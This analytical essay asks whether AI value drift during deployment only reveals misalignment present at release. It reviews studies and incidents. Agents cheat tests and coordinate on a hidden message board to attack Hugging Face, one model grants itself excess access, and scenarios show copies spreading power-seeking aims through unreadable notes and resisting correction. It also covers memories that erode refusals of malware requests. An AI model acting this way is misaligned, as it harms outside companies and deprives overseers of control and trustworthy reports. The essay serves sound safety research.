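*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a quick way to work out the cost. Over a journey of T steps, the first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the program is lost from then on, it gets T − t + 1 steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

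Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(T − t + 1) ≤ εT²

where the sum covers every step at which the first mistake could happen. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, this comes to 4.9 wrong steps, whereas a program that always recovered at once would average 0.1. Over 200 steps, the figures are 18.8 and 0.2. Doubling the length of the journey nearly quadruples the cost, because the program has almost twice the chance of getting lost and, on average, about twice as far left to go when it does.

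*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states the general result that, if the penalty at each step is at most 1, a program that errs at rate ε on the expert's inputs will incur a total penalty at most εT² higher than the expert's over T steps. For some tasks, the extra penalty does grow with the square of T. In one of them, a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. The paper's formula for this case implies that over a long enough sequence about half of the program's predictions will be wrong, however small ε is.

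The extra cost is much lower when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose a single mistake would add at most u to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate on the inputs that the program itself brings about. The extra cost is then at most uεT. Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon introduces DAgger, a training method that aims for this bound. The program acts, the expert says what he would have done in each situation it reached, and the program retrains on all the examples collected so far. DAgger did better than earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

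These results are compatible with the latent-misalignment view, because the later mistakes come from a failure to generalize to the edge of the road, which better training could have prevented. But a test on the expert's own inputs measures only ε, and the seriousness of the failure also depends on where the program's mistakes lead and how easily it recovers.

### An assistant with a contaminated memory

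An agent can get stuck repeating mistakes stored in its memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent that saved its own imperfect plans as examples for later use. It performed worse than a version that saved the correct plans, because agents tend to follow whatever examples they retrieve.

The effect on values is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose an assistant's memory is either clean or contaminated by a faulty note that leads it to favour the wrong things. After a session with a clean memory, there is a 0.1% chance that the assistant has written such a note. After a session with a contaminated one, there is a 1% chance that it has corrected or deleted the note. If cₜ is the probability that session t begins with a contaminated memory, then

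cₜ₊₁ = 0.001(1 − cₜ) + 0.99cₜ

The probability stops changing when new contamination balances recovery, so 0.001(1 − c) = 0.01c. This gives c = 1/11, which means that in the long run 9.1% of sessions begin with a contaminated memory. Contamination is rare, but it lasts for 100 sessions on average.

If the operator wipes the memory after every tenth session, the first session after a wipe always begins clean, and the tenth begins contaminated 0.9% of the time. The average over all ten is about 0.4%. The table repeats the calculation for two other recovery rates.

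| Chance of recovery per session | Contaminated sessions, memory kept | Contaminated sessions, memory wiped after every tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 0.44% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.35% |

In each row, the assistant has the same weights and dispositions whether or not anyone wipes its memory. It behaves well with a clean memory and badly with a contaminated one, and wiping changes only how often it starts with a clean one.

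The assistant's tendency to write a faulty note once in a thousand sessions was present at release, as a defender can point out, and it makes the assistant susceptible. But predicting how often this assistant will go wrong also requires knowing how long its memory lasts. A test of ten sessions that began with an empty memory would give roughly the figures in the right-hand column, so it would hardly distinguish an assistant that ends up contaminated half the time from one that ends up contaminated one time in a hundred.

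Recovery rates in real systems are harder to measure. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted a factual error in one reply of a conversation and followed it through later turns. They ran each of 144 conversations in four versions, in which the error could enter the assistant's memory, influence the simulated user's next question, do both, or do neither. The error's influence generally faded, but it lasted longer when the error had entered memory. Sometimes the error disappeared from ordinary replies while a trace remained in the memory or in the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, so an assistant may seem to have recovered when it hasn't.

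Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the user's question removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%. Wiping the memory may therefore work less well than the invented example assumes, because users can also carry a mistake forward in their questions.

Deleting a faulty note may also fail to remove the error if the agent can derive it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. An agent stores a bad rule and acts on it, and the records of those actions go into its memory. When it later draws lessons from the records, it may arrive at the same bad rule, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang et al. found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this.

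The proposed remedy is to keep the records but have the agent work out new guidance for each task and then discard it. On one set of simulated science tasks, an agent built on Llama-4-Scout succeeded 30.6% of the time with this method. When it kept both records and rules, it succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 9.4% for a standard agent with no such memory. These results measure competence, but a rule about whom to serve could presumably come back in the same way.

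### Agents that learn from their own experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that improve through use also become less safe. One of them, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds working on 50 software problems and summarized the strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context.

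The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without the memories and 54.4% with them, though its weights did not change. The share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It also solved more software problems, 60% compared with 46%, so a developer who measured only its coding performance would have seen an improvement.

The prompt may have caused some of the drop, because it told the agent it could use the strategies to help with its current task. When the researchers instead told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

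In another experiment, a customer-service agent handled requests from simulated customers for 100 rounds, and its ratings went into its memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its safety remained stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It came to associate refunds with good ratings and began to favour refunds whatever the customer had asked.

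The agent's own decision to grant that refund produced the evidence that changed its later decisions. If the same customer had arrived at round 10, the collapse might have come much earlier. If almost every copy would eventually meet such a customer, it would be fair to call this a foreseeable fault in the released agent, but a single history with ten test requests can't show whether they would.

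To study more models, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They made 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures that favoured a bad shortcut. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the memories. With them, unsafe responses in one run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a medical case, Gemini reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. These results show how easily memories can mislead a model, but not how often an agent would collect such memories by itself.

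Memories can make an agent less safe even when they contain no bad lesson. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents with fixed weights gather experience only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing household chores in a simulator. When the agents were then given harmful tasks, all seven models carried them out more often than before, on all three sets of tests. On 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

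When the agents kept adding to their memories during use, the rate rose early and then stayed high. For one agent, built on Qwen3-32B, it rose from about 52% to about 55% over more than 800 steps and never returned to its starting level.

A longer context alone might have caused this, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful browser tasks with the extra instructions, compared with 51% with memories it had built up during use. Claude carried out 17% and 22% respectively, so the content of the memories mattered for both models.

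Most of that content described ordinary actions, such as opening a container and putting something in it, or actions that are dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting a flame. It showed the agents how to finish tasks but not when to decline them. In other cases, an agent had only learned from its memories to format its plans correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it would previously have failed. This explained 38.9% of the cases in which memory made Claude unsafe in the household tests. An agent that changes in this way has become more competent, but its values may not have changed.

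When Zhao and colleagues let agents gather experience from harmful tasks too, memories of refusing kept the rate of harmful actions down. But the agents succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

The latent-goal reading fits Zhao and colleagues' agents better than the customer-service agent. GPT-4o was already carrying out more than a third of the harmful browser tasks before it had any memories, and even reminders of unrelated chores increased that share. Much of the willingness must therefore have come from the model. But this was a willingness to follow instructions rather than a goal of causing harm, and a few memories of refusing could reduce it. The customer-service agent's preference for refunds came largely from its history, so it is a case of susceptibility.

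### When the weights change

In these experiments, deleting the memories would have restored the original inputs, but self-training changes the model itself. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained with a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns from whether the code works, using no outside data.

The models became better at mathematics and mostly better at coding, but less safe. On a standard set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models, which specialized in code, almost stopped refusing to write malware, with refusal rates falling from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. When the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps, the decline was gradual, unlike the customer-service agent's sudden collapse.

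The researchers found nothing harmful in the problems one of the models had invented. They also collected the model's correct solutions and fine-tuned its original version directly on them. The share of safe responses fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-training. The feedback loop was therefore not necessary for the damage, since ordinary training on a fixed set of harmless examples caused more. The two coding models also refused less than a third of the malware requests to begin with, so they are poor examples of systems that started out aligned.

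Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow and that almost any further training can wear it away. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) offers some support. During repeated fine-tuning, the examples that changed the weights most sped up the model's return to its pretrained behaviour, while those that changed them moderately let it learn its task with little loss of alignment. Someone who thinks drift only reveals initial misalignment can reasonably say that the pretrained behaviour was there all along, but the choice of training examples still affected how fast the model returned to it.

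The training method also affects how much alignment shifts. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted four small alignment-trained models to mathematics or programming, then measured 15 aspects of alignment, from truthfulness to acceptance of being shut down. Fine-tuning on worked solutions shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

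In further tests on two of the models, the researchers added a penalty during fine-tuning for departing from the original model's probabilities. The strongest penalty reduced the average shift from 4.68 points to 2.29. Since the starting weights were the same, these differences came from the update method. The shifts from fine-tuning were also about as beneficial as harmful, which would be unexpected if training mainly uncovered hidden misalignment. The penalty reduced some of the improvements too.

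### What counts as the starting disposition?

A defender of the view that drift only reveals initial misalignment could say that the learning rule was part of the system from the start, so whatever it produces was too. Whether this is right depends on how much counts as part of the system's starting disposition.

If only the released weights count, the claim that later misalignment was already present can be false. Suppose a model refuses to write malware today but would stop refusing after a month of training on coding problems. At release, it is disposed to become a model that would write malware on request, but it isn't yet disposed to write it. Similarly, an ordinary steel needle can pick up pins after someone strokes it with a magnet, but it wasn't a magnet before.

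A claim that includes the learning rule is still worth testing. A defender might predict that a particular model, updated in a particular way on ordinary programming work, will stop refusing most of the requests it now refuses. Anyone could check this by training several copies. Shao and colleagues' results make the prediction plausible for their two coding models. But if it came true, the fault would lie in the combination of model and method, as Elcock and colleagues' comparison shows.

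The claim becomes empty if a system's starting dispositions also include its future data, because "initial" then loses its ordinary meaning. Suppose two identical copies will learn from different records, one from a hospital's and the other from a casino's. By this definition, they would differ in initial alignment on the day of release, even though no test could tell them apart.

Over long periods of learning, the standard for alignment can change as well as the model. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) observes that ideas of desirable behaviour shift over time and that people sometimes disagree about them. It recommends training a model on current preferences while anchoring it to behaviour that developers have already approved. A model updated for five years might match its developers' wishes at each stage and still look misaligned by the standard they had at its release.

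### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

If one update can shift a model's values slightly, many updates might shift them a long way. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that becomes 1% less compliant with safety rules in each generation. After 50 generations it has lost about 40% of its compliance, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6. This assumes that every generation reduces compliance and nothing restores it. If each generation were instead equally likely to raise or lower a compliance score by one point, the score after 50 generations would typically be about 7 points above or below where it started.

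Clymer and colleagues examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which implies that repeatedly modifying an aligned system will tend to make it misaligned. According to the hypothesis, this happens even if developers select for alignment at every stage, provided that they rely on fixed and imperfect measures of it. The hypothesis conflicts with the latent-misalignment view because the system it describes has no misalignment at the start.

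Clymer and colleagues use an analogy to entropy. A warm pot in a cold room cools because heat concentrated in the pot is a very particular arrangement, and the random motion of molecules spreads the heat out. An aligned system is also in a very particular arrangement, so random changes to its weights or memory should usually disturb its alignment.

Developers can keep correcting a system, but correction may eventually stop working if the test is fixed. When developers train a language model for too long against a fixed reward model (a model that scores its replies), the language model learns to exploit the scoring, for instance by using words such as "wedding" that happen to score well.

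They then object to their own argument. Developers will remove or correct any visibly misaligned system, so a system that drifts for long has to become misaligned while still passing their tests. That is also a very particular arrangement, so it is unclear why random changes should lead from alignment to hidden misalignment more often than the reverse.

One possible explanation for drift is that there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. This explanation would require three things. Secretly misaligned models would have to occupy much more of the space of possible weights than aligned ones. Training would have to be able to reach them from aligned models without passing through versions that perform badly. And long training would have to end up in the larger region wherever it began. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

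They built two small simulations to see how fast drift might happen. One has a population of 10,000 agents, all aligned at first. Each agent has its own probability of drifting at each step, and any misalignment it develops is either detectable or not. The simulation leaves undetectable misaligned agents in place and replaces detectable ones with new aligned agents, whose traits it draws from those in the current population.

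Alignment in this population declined surprisingly slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the population lost about as much alignment between steps 20 and 40 as between steps 40 and 80. The decline slows because agents that drift quickly soon get caught, and after 20 steps most of the remaining ones take longer than 20 steps to drift. But the speed depends heavily on the mix of agents at the start. If few of them drift slowly, a lot of undetectable misalignment can build up before the decline levels off.

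The other simulation applies gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, to a "model" made of four numbers. They represent its capability, its alignment, and the bias and variability of a detector that measures its alignment. Training rewards capability and a high detector reading, and it occasionally lowers alignment very slightly.

The detector's reading of the model's alignment can't go above 100%. When it falls below that, training raises it partly by improving the model's alignment and partly by making the detector score the same level of alignment higher. Over time the detector overestimates alignment more and more, so alignment can fall unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where each blow drives the nail in a little but also pushes the box further away.

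Fooling the detector might damage parts of the model that are needed for other work. When the simulation included a penalty to reflect this, alignment no longer fell to zero.

The simulations also differ in how much of the later misalignment comes from the starting conditions. In the population simulation, each agent starts with a fixed probability of drifting, so a defender of the view that drift only reveals initial misalignment could call the agents susceptible. In the four-number model, the decline comes from the updates and the detector, and nothing in the starting numbers corresponds to it. Both simulations assume that agents begin aligned and can drift, so they can't show that real systems do.

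Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two real models, Llama and GPT-4o mini, on general instructions that neither favoured nor opposed alignment. In one test scenario, a model helping its developer lobby against a compulsory off-switch could give honest technical advice or exaggerate the dangers to protect its own freedom. Llama remained stable, while GPT-4o mini's misalignment rose and then fell. The hypothesis predicts neither result.

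They thought the hypothesis was probably false of the agents of the time, partly because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that hadn't been trained to be harmless or honest. If the hypothesis were true, this model should have been much more likely than others to pursue bad aims coherently, yet its written reasoning was mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen in other models resembled characters from pretraining data or behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than goals acquired by chance.

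Clymer and colleagues were less sure about future systems, which may go through more training, keep longer memories and become better at hiding misalignment. But developers may be able to choose systems that drift slowly, and AI systems could do much of the work of detecting drift. The researchers also note that many people keep roughly the same values for a decade or more.

If they are right that well-aligned systems seldom drift, the latent-misalignment view gains some support, because a system that has drifted probably had some weakness to begin with. But the hypothesis is mainly about coherent, hidden misalignment, and drift can be much simpler. The customer-service agent openly handed out refunds after one good rating, and the coding agent became far more willing to write malware after three rounds of work on ordinary software problems.

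## Can misalignment that was rare at release become common in use?

Each of those agents changed through its own history. But a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and if they can read one another's notes, one copy's history can change the others. In deployment-time spread, a misaligned tendency passes from a few copies or contexts to many during use. A tendency too rare to show up in tests before release could become common this way, even if the weights stayed the same.

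### How a rare value could spread

Alex Mallen describes the danger in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). A "meme", in the older sense used here, is an idea that spreads as people copy it from one another. Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes notices it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something trivial in response, such as replacing meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note in a memory store that humans can't read, encouraging later copies to improve the treatment of AIs. Over time the concern might become strong enough for the copies to try to take power over the company, perhaps by secretly corrupting the data used to train its next model. Mallen adds that the copies' motives might be justifiable.

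The message could also travel through other persistent state, such as shared code, an office chat or weights that the developer updates every few days. But not all training during use would carry a message from one copy to the next. If people's ratings of the AI's work determine the update, people decide what the model learns, and a copy could pass on an idea only by gaming that process.

Mallen is mainly worried about behavioural schemers, which Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* defines as AIs that eventually take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. A training-time schemer fits the latent-goal reading exactly because it already games its training to gain power later, but a behavioural schemer might have had no such plan when its developer released it.

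Mallen's later essay, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, suggests several ways a copy might acquire the ambitious aim. It might happen by chance, and would need to happen only once. The copy might receive a task so ambitious that it seems to call for large effects on the world. It might hide a mistake, then have to cover up that concealment, until it had a lot to lose from being discovered. Or it might have learned in training to seek reward, realize in deployment that nobody is giving any, and start to wonder what it should want instead.

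Once a long-term aim exists, it has an advantage in spreading, because an AI with such an aim will achieve more of it if tomorrow's copies share it. Almost any long-term aim therefore gives an AI a reason to recruit other copies, whereas an AI that wants only a good score on today's task has little reason to care what tomorrow's copies want.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that a session with a bad aim leaves notes that k later sessions read, and that each reader adopts the aim with probability p. On average, the session produces

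R = kp

new sessions with the aim. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number to describe how a disease spreads. If p is 2% and each session reaches 20 readers, R is 0.4. The aim soon dies out, after affecting an average of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, sessions in total. If each session reaches 100 readers, R is 2, and the expected number of new sessions doubles each round. The tenth round would bring about 1,000 of them, provided there were still enough sessions without the aim.

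The weights largely determine p for a given note, but k depends on how the developer has connected the sessions and how hard each affected session tries to reach others. Mallen's argument about long-term aims is therefore largely that k will be high for such aims.

Tests before release could easily miss such a process. If the aim arises on its own in one session in a million, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including even one case. If each test session starts with an empty memory, any case that did arise couldn't spread. Developers could fill a test system with artificial memories, but Mallen points out that they may be unable to reproduce the long chain of events that determines which memories a real system keeps.

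### Would training have produced the same values first?

A commenter on Mallen's 2025 essay gives a strong reason to think power-seeking values probably wouldn't spread this way. Training and deployment both produce variations and favour some over others, so although the two processes differ, their results should be correlated. If long-term aims spread in deployment because they are simpler or easier to find than short-term ones, they should have had the same advantage in training. So if training produced no power-seeking values, they are probably hard to find, and deployment is unlikely to produce them either.

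The commenter also thinks that deployment affects a model less than reinforcement learning does, at least when memories consist of text. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, whereas a text memory only gives a fixed model something to read. The commenter doubts that even a search much more aggressive than ordinary use could find a note that would turn a current model such as Claude or GPT into a schemer. If so, p in the invented example would be close to zero for such notes. If p were one in 100,000, even a note with 10,000 readers would have an R of only 0.1.

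This argument concerns what a developer can infer from a clean result in training, which depends on why the result was clean. A village may have had no serious fires because its houses are made of stone or because it has an excellent fire brigade, and it can safely send the brigade home only in the first case. The commenter accepts that the argument is weaker if developers worked hard to prevent scheming during training but did nothing about it afterwards.

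The commenter's argument also implies that whatever spreads in deployment should resemble the faults that developers have already seen in training. In the near future, that would mean careless work and cheating on tasks rather than attempts to gain power. This is close to the latent-misalignment view, although the commenter doesn't deny that such faults could spread.

Mallen replies that ambitious aims needn't be easy to find in general. They might come from an especially ambitious task, from reflection, or from an ideology that an AI develops. The commenter then asks why such an aim would outcompete short-term ones once it had arisen. A selection process can favour memories that bring benefits quickly or slowly, but waiting for slow results leaves time for fewer rounds.

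For example, suppose one kind of note gets copied 1% more often than its rivals in each round. Its numbers relative to theirs would grow about 38-fold in a year with daily rounds, but only 2% with a round every six months. Notes that are good at getting copied today would therefore tend to become more common than notes that serve a plan for next year. An AI with a long-term plan could imitate the short-term notes while it waited, but the commenter thinks this is no more natural than an AI gaming its training, which by assumption hadn't happened.

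Mallen answers that an AI may start deployment without the short-term aims that would spread best there. Training may have taught it to score well on the current task, but not to care whether later copies read its notes. The first AI to exploit shared memory might then have a long-term plan, and the plan might persist because the AI was trying to preserve it. The commenter replies that one could say the same about training.

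### Does lasting work make long-term aims more natural?

Mallen thinks training and deployment differ in an important way. In training, almost nothing an AI does affects the world after the exercise ends, apart from the update to its weights. In deployment, its work stays in use and later copies continue it. If an AI fixes a company's software on Monday, another copy may undo the fix by Friday, so the first AI has more reason to think about that copy's goals.

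Continual learning would make the difference larger. Mallen imagines an AI that is researching how people can supervise more capable AIs and sees a way to get a high rating by cheating. If it works honestly, the next update may favour a version that cheats more. An AI that cares about the project therefore has a reason to protect its aims from the update so that it can keep working honestly. Its aim is the one its developers wanted, but it has begun to resist the process they use to correct it. This is mostly a concern about future systems, although Cursor already updates Composer in a similar way.

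The commenter at first thinks lasting work makes little difference, because what matters is how soon a memory is selected for or against. If a company kept or deleted memories every evening based on that day's results, an aim whose benefits came the next year would be no more likely to survive because the AI's code was still in use by then.

Mallen then explains that the point is about how the AI thinks as well as selection. The commenter agrees that thinking about long-term consequences is more natural in deployment, but adds that an AI can do this without scheming. For scheming to result, the notes would also have to encourage the AI to act on those thoughts by deceiving its developers or seeking power over them. The commenter expects text notes, and the edits copies make to them, to be more benign than the changes reinforcement learning makes to weights. The commenter accepts that memories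 in other forms could be worse, but thinks this is difficult to predict.

Mallen concedes that a clean result from training lowers the risk of spread, but doesn't think this makes spread a smaller danger than scheming that begins in training. Mallen is only weakly confident in one part of the case, that long-term planning may be the most likely way for an AI to start caring about its influence on later copies.

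The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about power-seeking in a frozen model with text memories. In the experiments where a few memories greatly changed a model's behaviour, the model mostly took bad shortcuts or became more willing to follow harmful instructions. These experiments show that p can be high for modest faults, but not that it is high for plans to take power. Once the weights change during use, the commenter's point about fixed weights no longer applies, and Mallen's case is stronger.

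### Grok and "MechaHitler"

Mallen's 2025 essay calls memetic spread speculative and says there are no clear examples of it. A possible example came in July 2025 from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (Ha, 2025) reports that Grok repeated antisemitic memes, expressed support for Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". By 8 July, it appeared to have stopped giving text answers in public (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), which criticizes AI companies for mostly ignoring such risks, cites the episode as a case of a character trait that spread during deployment.

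xAI blamed its own software. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*, the company traced the behaviour to an update that was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had made Grok susceptible to the posts that users had already written. A longer extract, which Willison (2025) published, includes some of the instructions responsible. They told Grok to reply like a human, keep its posts engaging, and follow the tone and context of the user. As a result, Grok gave priority to matching the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, and reinforced whatever leanings users had already drawn out of it.

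Musk gave a different explanation, writing in a post quoted by PolitiFact that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This puts at least some of the blame on the model's dispositions, as a defender of the latent-misalignment view would. An instruction to match a user's tone shouldn't be enough to make a well-aligned assistant praise Hitler. The two explanations are compatible, since either removing the instruction or training a less compliant model could have prevented the posts. Finding out how much the model contributed would require giving other chatbots the same instructions and threads.

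Those 16 hours are a less convincing example of spread. Within a thread, one hateful post could make the next more likely. But all the threads ran under the same faulty instructions, so many could have gone wrong at once without influencing one another. The change was also brief, and it was a change in the company's instructions to the model rather than a drift in the model's values.

Clearer evidence of spread came a few days later. By then xAI had released a newer model, Grok 4. In another statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that the model tended to search the internet when someone asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". The posts of an earlier Grok were now affecting a later one. By keeping those posts in circulation, people had served as a long-term memory for AI systems, a possibility that a reader of Mallen's essay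 had raised.

But Grok 4 picked up a name, and nothing in xAI's statement suggests that it also picked up new aims. Its training also seems to have left it unusually prone to take its identity from the internet. When someone asked for its opinion on a topic, it would search for what xAI or Musk had said and try to agree with them. On the susceptibility reading, this fault was present at release, and a bad search result was enough to expose it. xAI dealt with both problems by changing the prompts, which stopped the model from searching for the meme, although the meme was still online.

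### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

A much larger case came a year later, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. The test's creators put the share at roughly 30–40%.

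Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to get a passing score, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. On 8 July, one of them posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on this unsanctioned board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how their test was scored.

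On 11 July, after one agent reported a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. During this period, 533 agents were active on the board. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the board's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers.

The 90% figure covers only the agents that found the board, a small fraction of all those OpenAI had launched. Most of the agents that found it were already looking for a way to cheat, usually because they had an impossible task. The high rate shows how the idea spread within a group that was likely to accept it, not that nine out of ten copies of these models would attack a company if invited.

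Several facts favour the latent-misalignment view. According to a presentation by OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared system and erased the messages on an earlier board. It let experiments restart on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. The agent that set up the main board didn't know that others had begun communicating a few hours earlier. Erasing the old messages had not removed the agents' tendency to write new ones.

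The attack may not have required any new goal either. An agent already trying to get a passing score could have treated Hugging Face as one more place to look for clues. The board would then have given it a new way to pursue the same goal.

That explanation doesn't fit everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that the others could learn from the results. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally refuse, and *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that Redwood Research would expect such agents to be selfish. Other agents had recruited these volunteers, sometimes by putting considerable pressure on them. The recruiters often chose agents that had little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Still, these agents were now working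 for a shared project that OpenAI had not given to any of them.

The project also had organizers. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to this one. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time, and activity on the board fell sharply. A copy of the same model with the same task but no access to the board would have had no assignments to accept and nobody to help. This supports the separate-risk view, because an account of a single copy would leave out much of what determined the group's behavior.

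The agents may have cooperated so readily because of their training. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If they learned in training to treat requests from other agents as instructions, the susceptibility existed before the test began. But the investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from their report whether this happened.

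The fault that spread in the incident was cheating, which developers already knew from training, as the commenter beneath Mallen's essay had predicted. The investigators describe no plan by the agents to gain lasting power over OpenAI. But plain text was enough to draw hundreds of agents into a serious attack on an outside company within hours, so text memories can make familiar faults much more dangerous even if they rarely produce new values.

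It remains weak evidence about how values change in ordinary use. The agents were taking an evaluation, many had tasks they couldn't honestly complete, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have overstated how coordinated the agents were or described their reasoning too charitably.

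A better test would vary the tasks and the board separately. If copies with impossible tasks tried similar attacks when they worked alone, the board mainly made the attacks more effective. If copies with solvable tasks abandoned their work to join the attack after reading the board, the board had spread an aim that their own tasks gave them no reason to adopt.

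## Would better training make safeguards against drift unnecessary?

Whatever such a test showed, OpenAI would still have to decide how to stop its agents from doing the same thing again. If value drift is only misgeneralization, the natural answer is to train models better and skip special protections against drift. Those protections have drawbacks. For example, wiping the memory of Shao and colleagues' coding agent for safety would also erase the strategies that helped it solve more software problems.

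Training can remove some faults at their source. Adding a few levels with the coin in random places largely cured the CoinRun agent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a similar approach with a much larger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily itself and released to selected customers in April 2026. When early versions met obstacles in internal use, they occasionally took reckless measures, such as giving themselves more access than they should have had. Anthropic considered this mainly a case of accidental misgeneralization. Its engineers added training environments that tempted the model to take such measures and penalized it for doing so. They deliberately made these environments unlike the company's own tests and didn't try to reproduce the settings where the trouble had occurred, so any improvement in those settings would have come from generalization.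 All the severe incidents Anthropic observed came from versions that predated some of its most effective training changes.

Some of the new environments began after the model had already misbehaved, and taught it to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making things worse. DAgger similarly shows a driving program how to get back from the edge of the road. Better training can therefore prevent a first mistake and also make a model more likely to recover if it makes one, which matters a great deal for an agent that keeps notes.

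Training will never be perfect, but a defender of the latent-misalignment view can say that existing protections already cover the problems it leaves. A company that worries about a model with bad aims from the start will limit which files the model can open, ask a second person to approve risky steps, and keep copies of anything the model might delete. These measures work just as well against a model that acquires bad aims later.

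Anthropic's approach to assessing risk fits this argument. Anthropic separately estimates how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The second estimate doesn't depend much on when the model went wrong. If an agent picked up a bad idea on the open internet and brought it back into the company, its actions there would face the same limits and oversight as any other agent's. Protections aimed at drift would be even less necessary if whatever spreads in deployment also tends to show up in training, as the commenter on Mallen's essay argued.

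### Does the same cause call for the same remedy?

Phenylketonuria is a genetic disorder in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Without treatment, children usually develop severe intellectual disabilities. Although the cause is present from conception, the main treatment has long been a diet low in phenylalanine. If doctors had waited for a genetic cure, generations of children would have gone without help.

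A fault in a model's weights may likewise be easiest to treat by changing what the model reads. The choice of remedy also depends on who has to act. A hospital that buys an assistant can't retrain it, but it can decide how long the assistant keeps its notes and who may write to them. Even the developer may need time to develop a remedy, and users may need protection in the meantime. Anthropic took several months to develop its remedies for one cluster of faults, in which models resorted to blackmail in tests.

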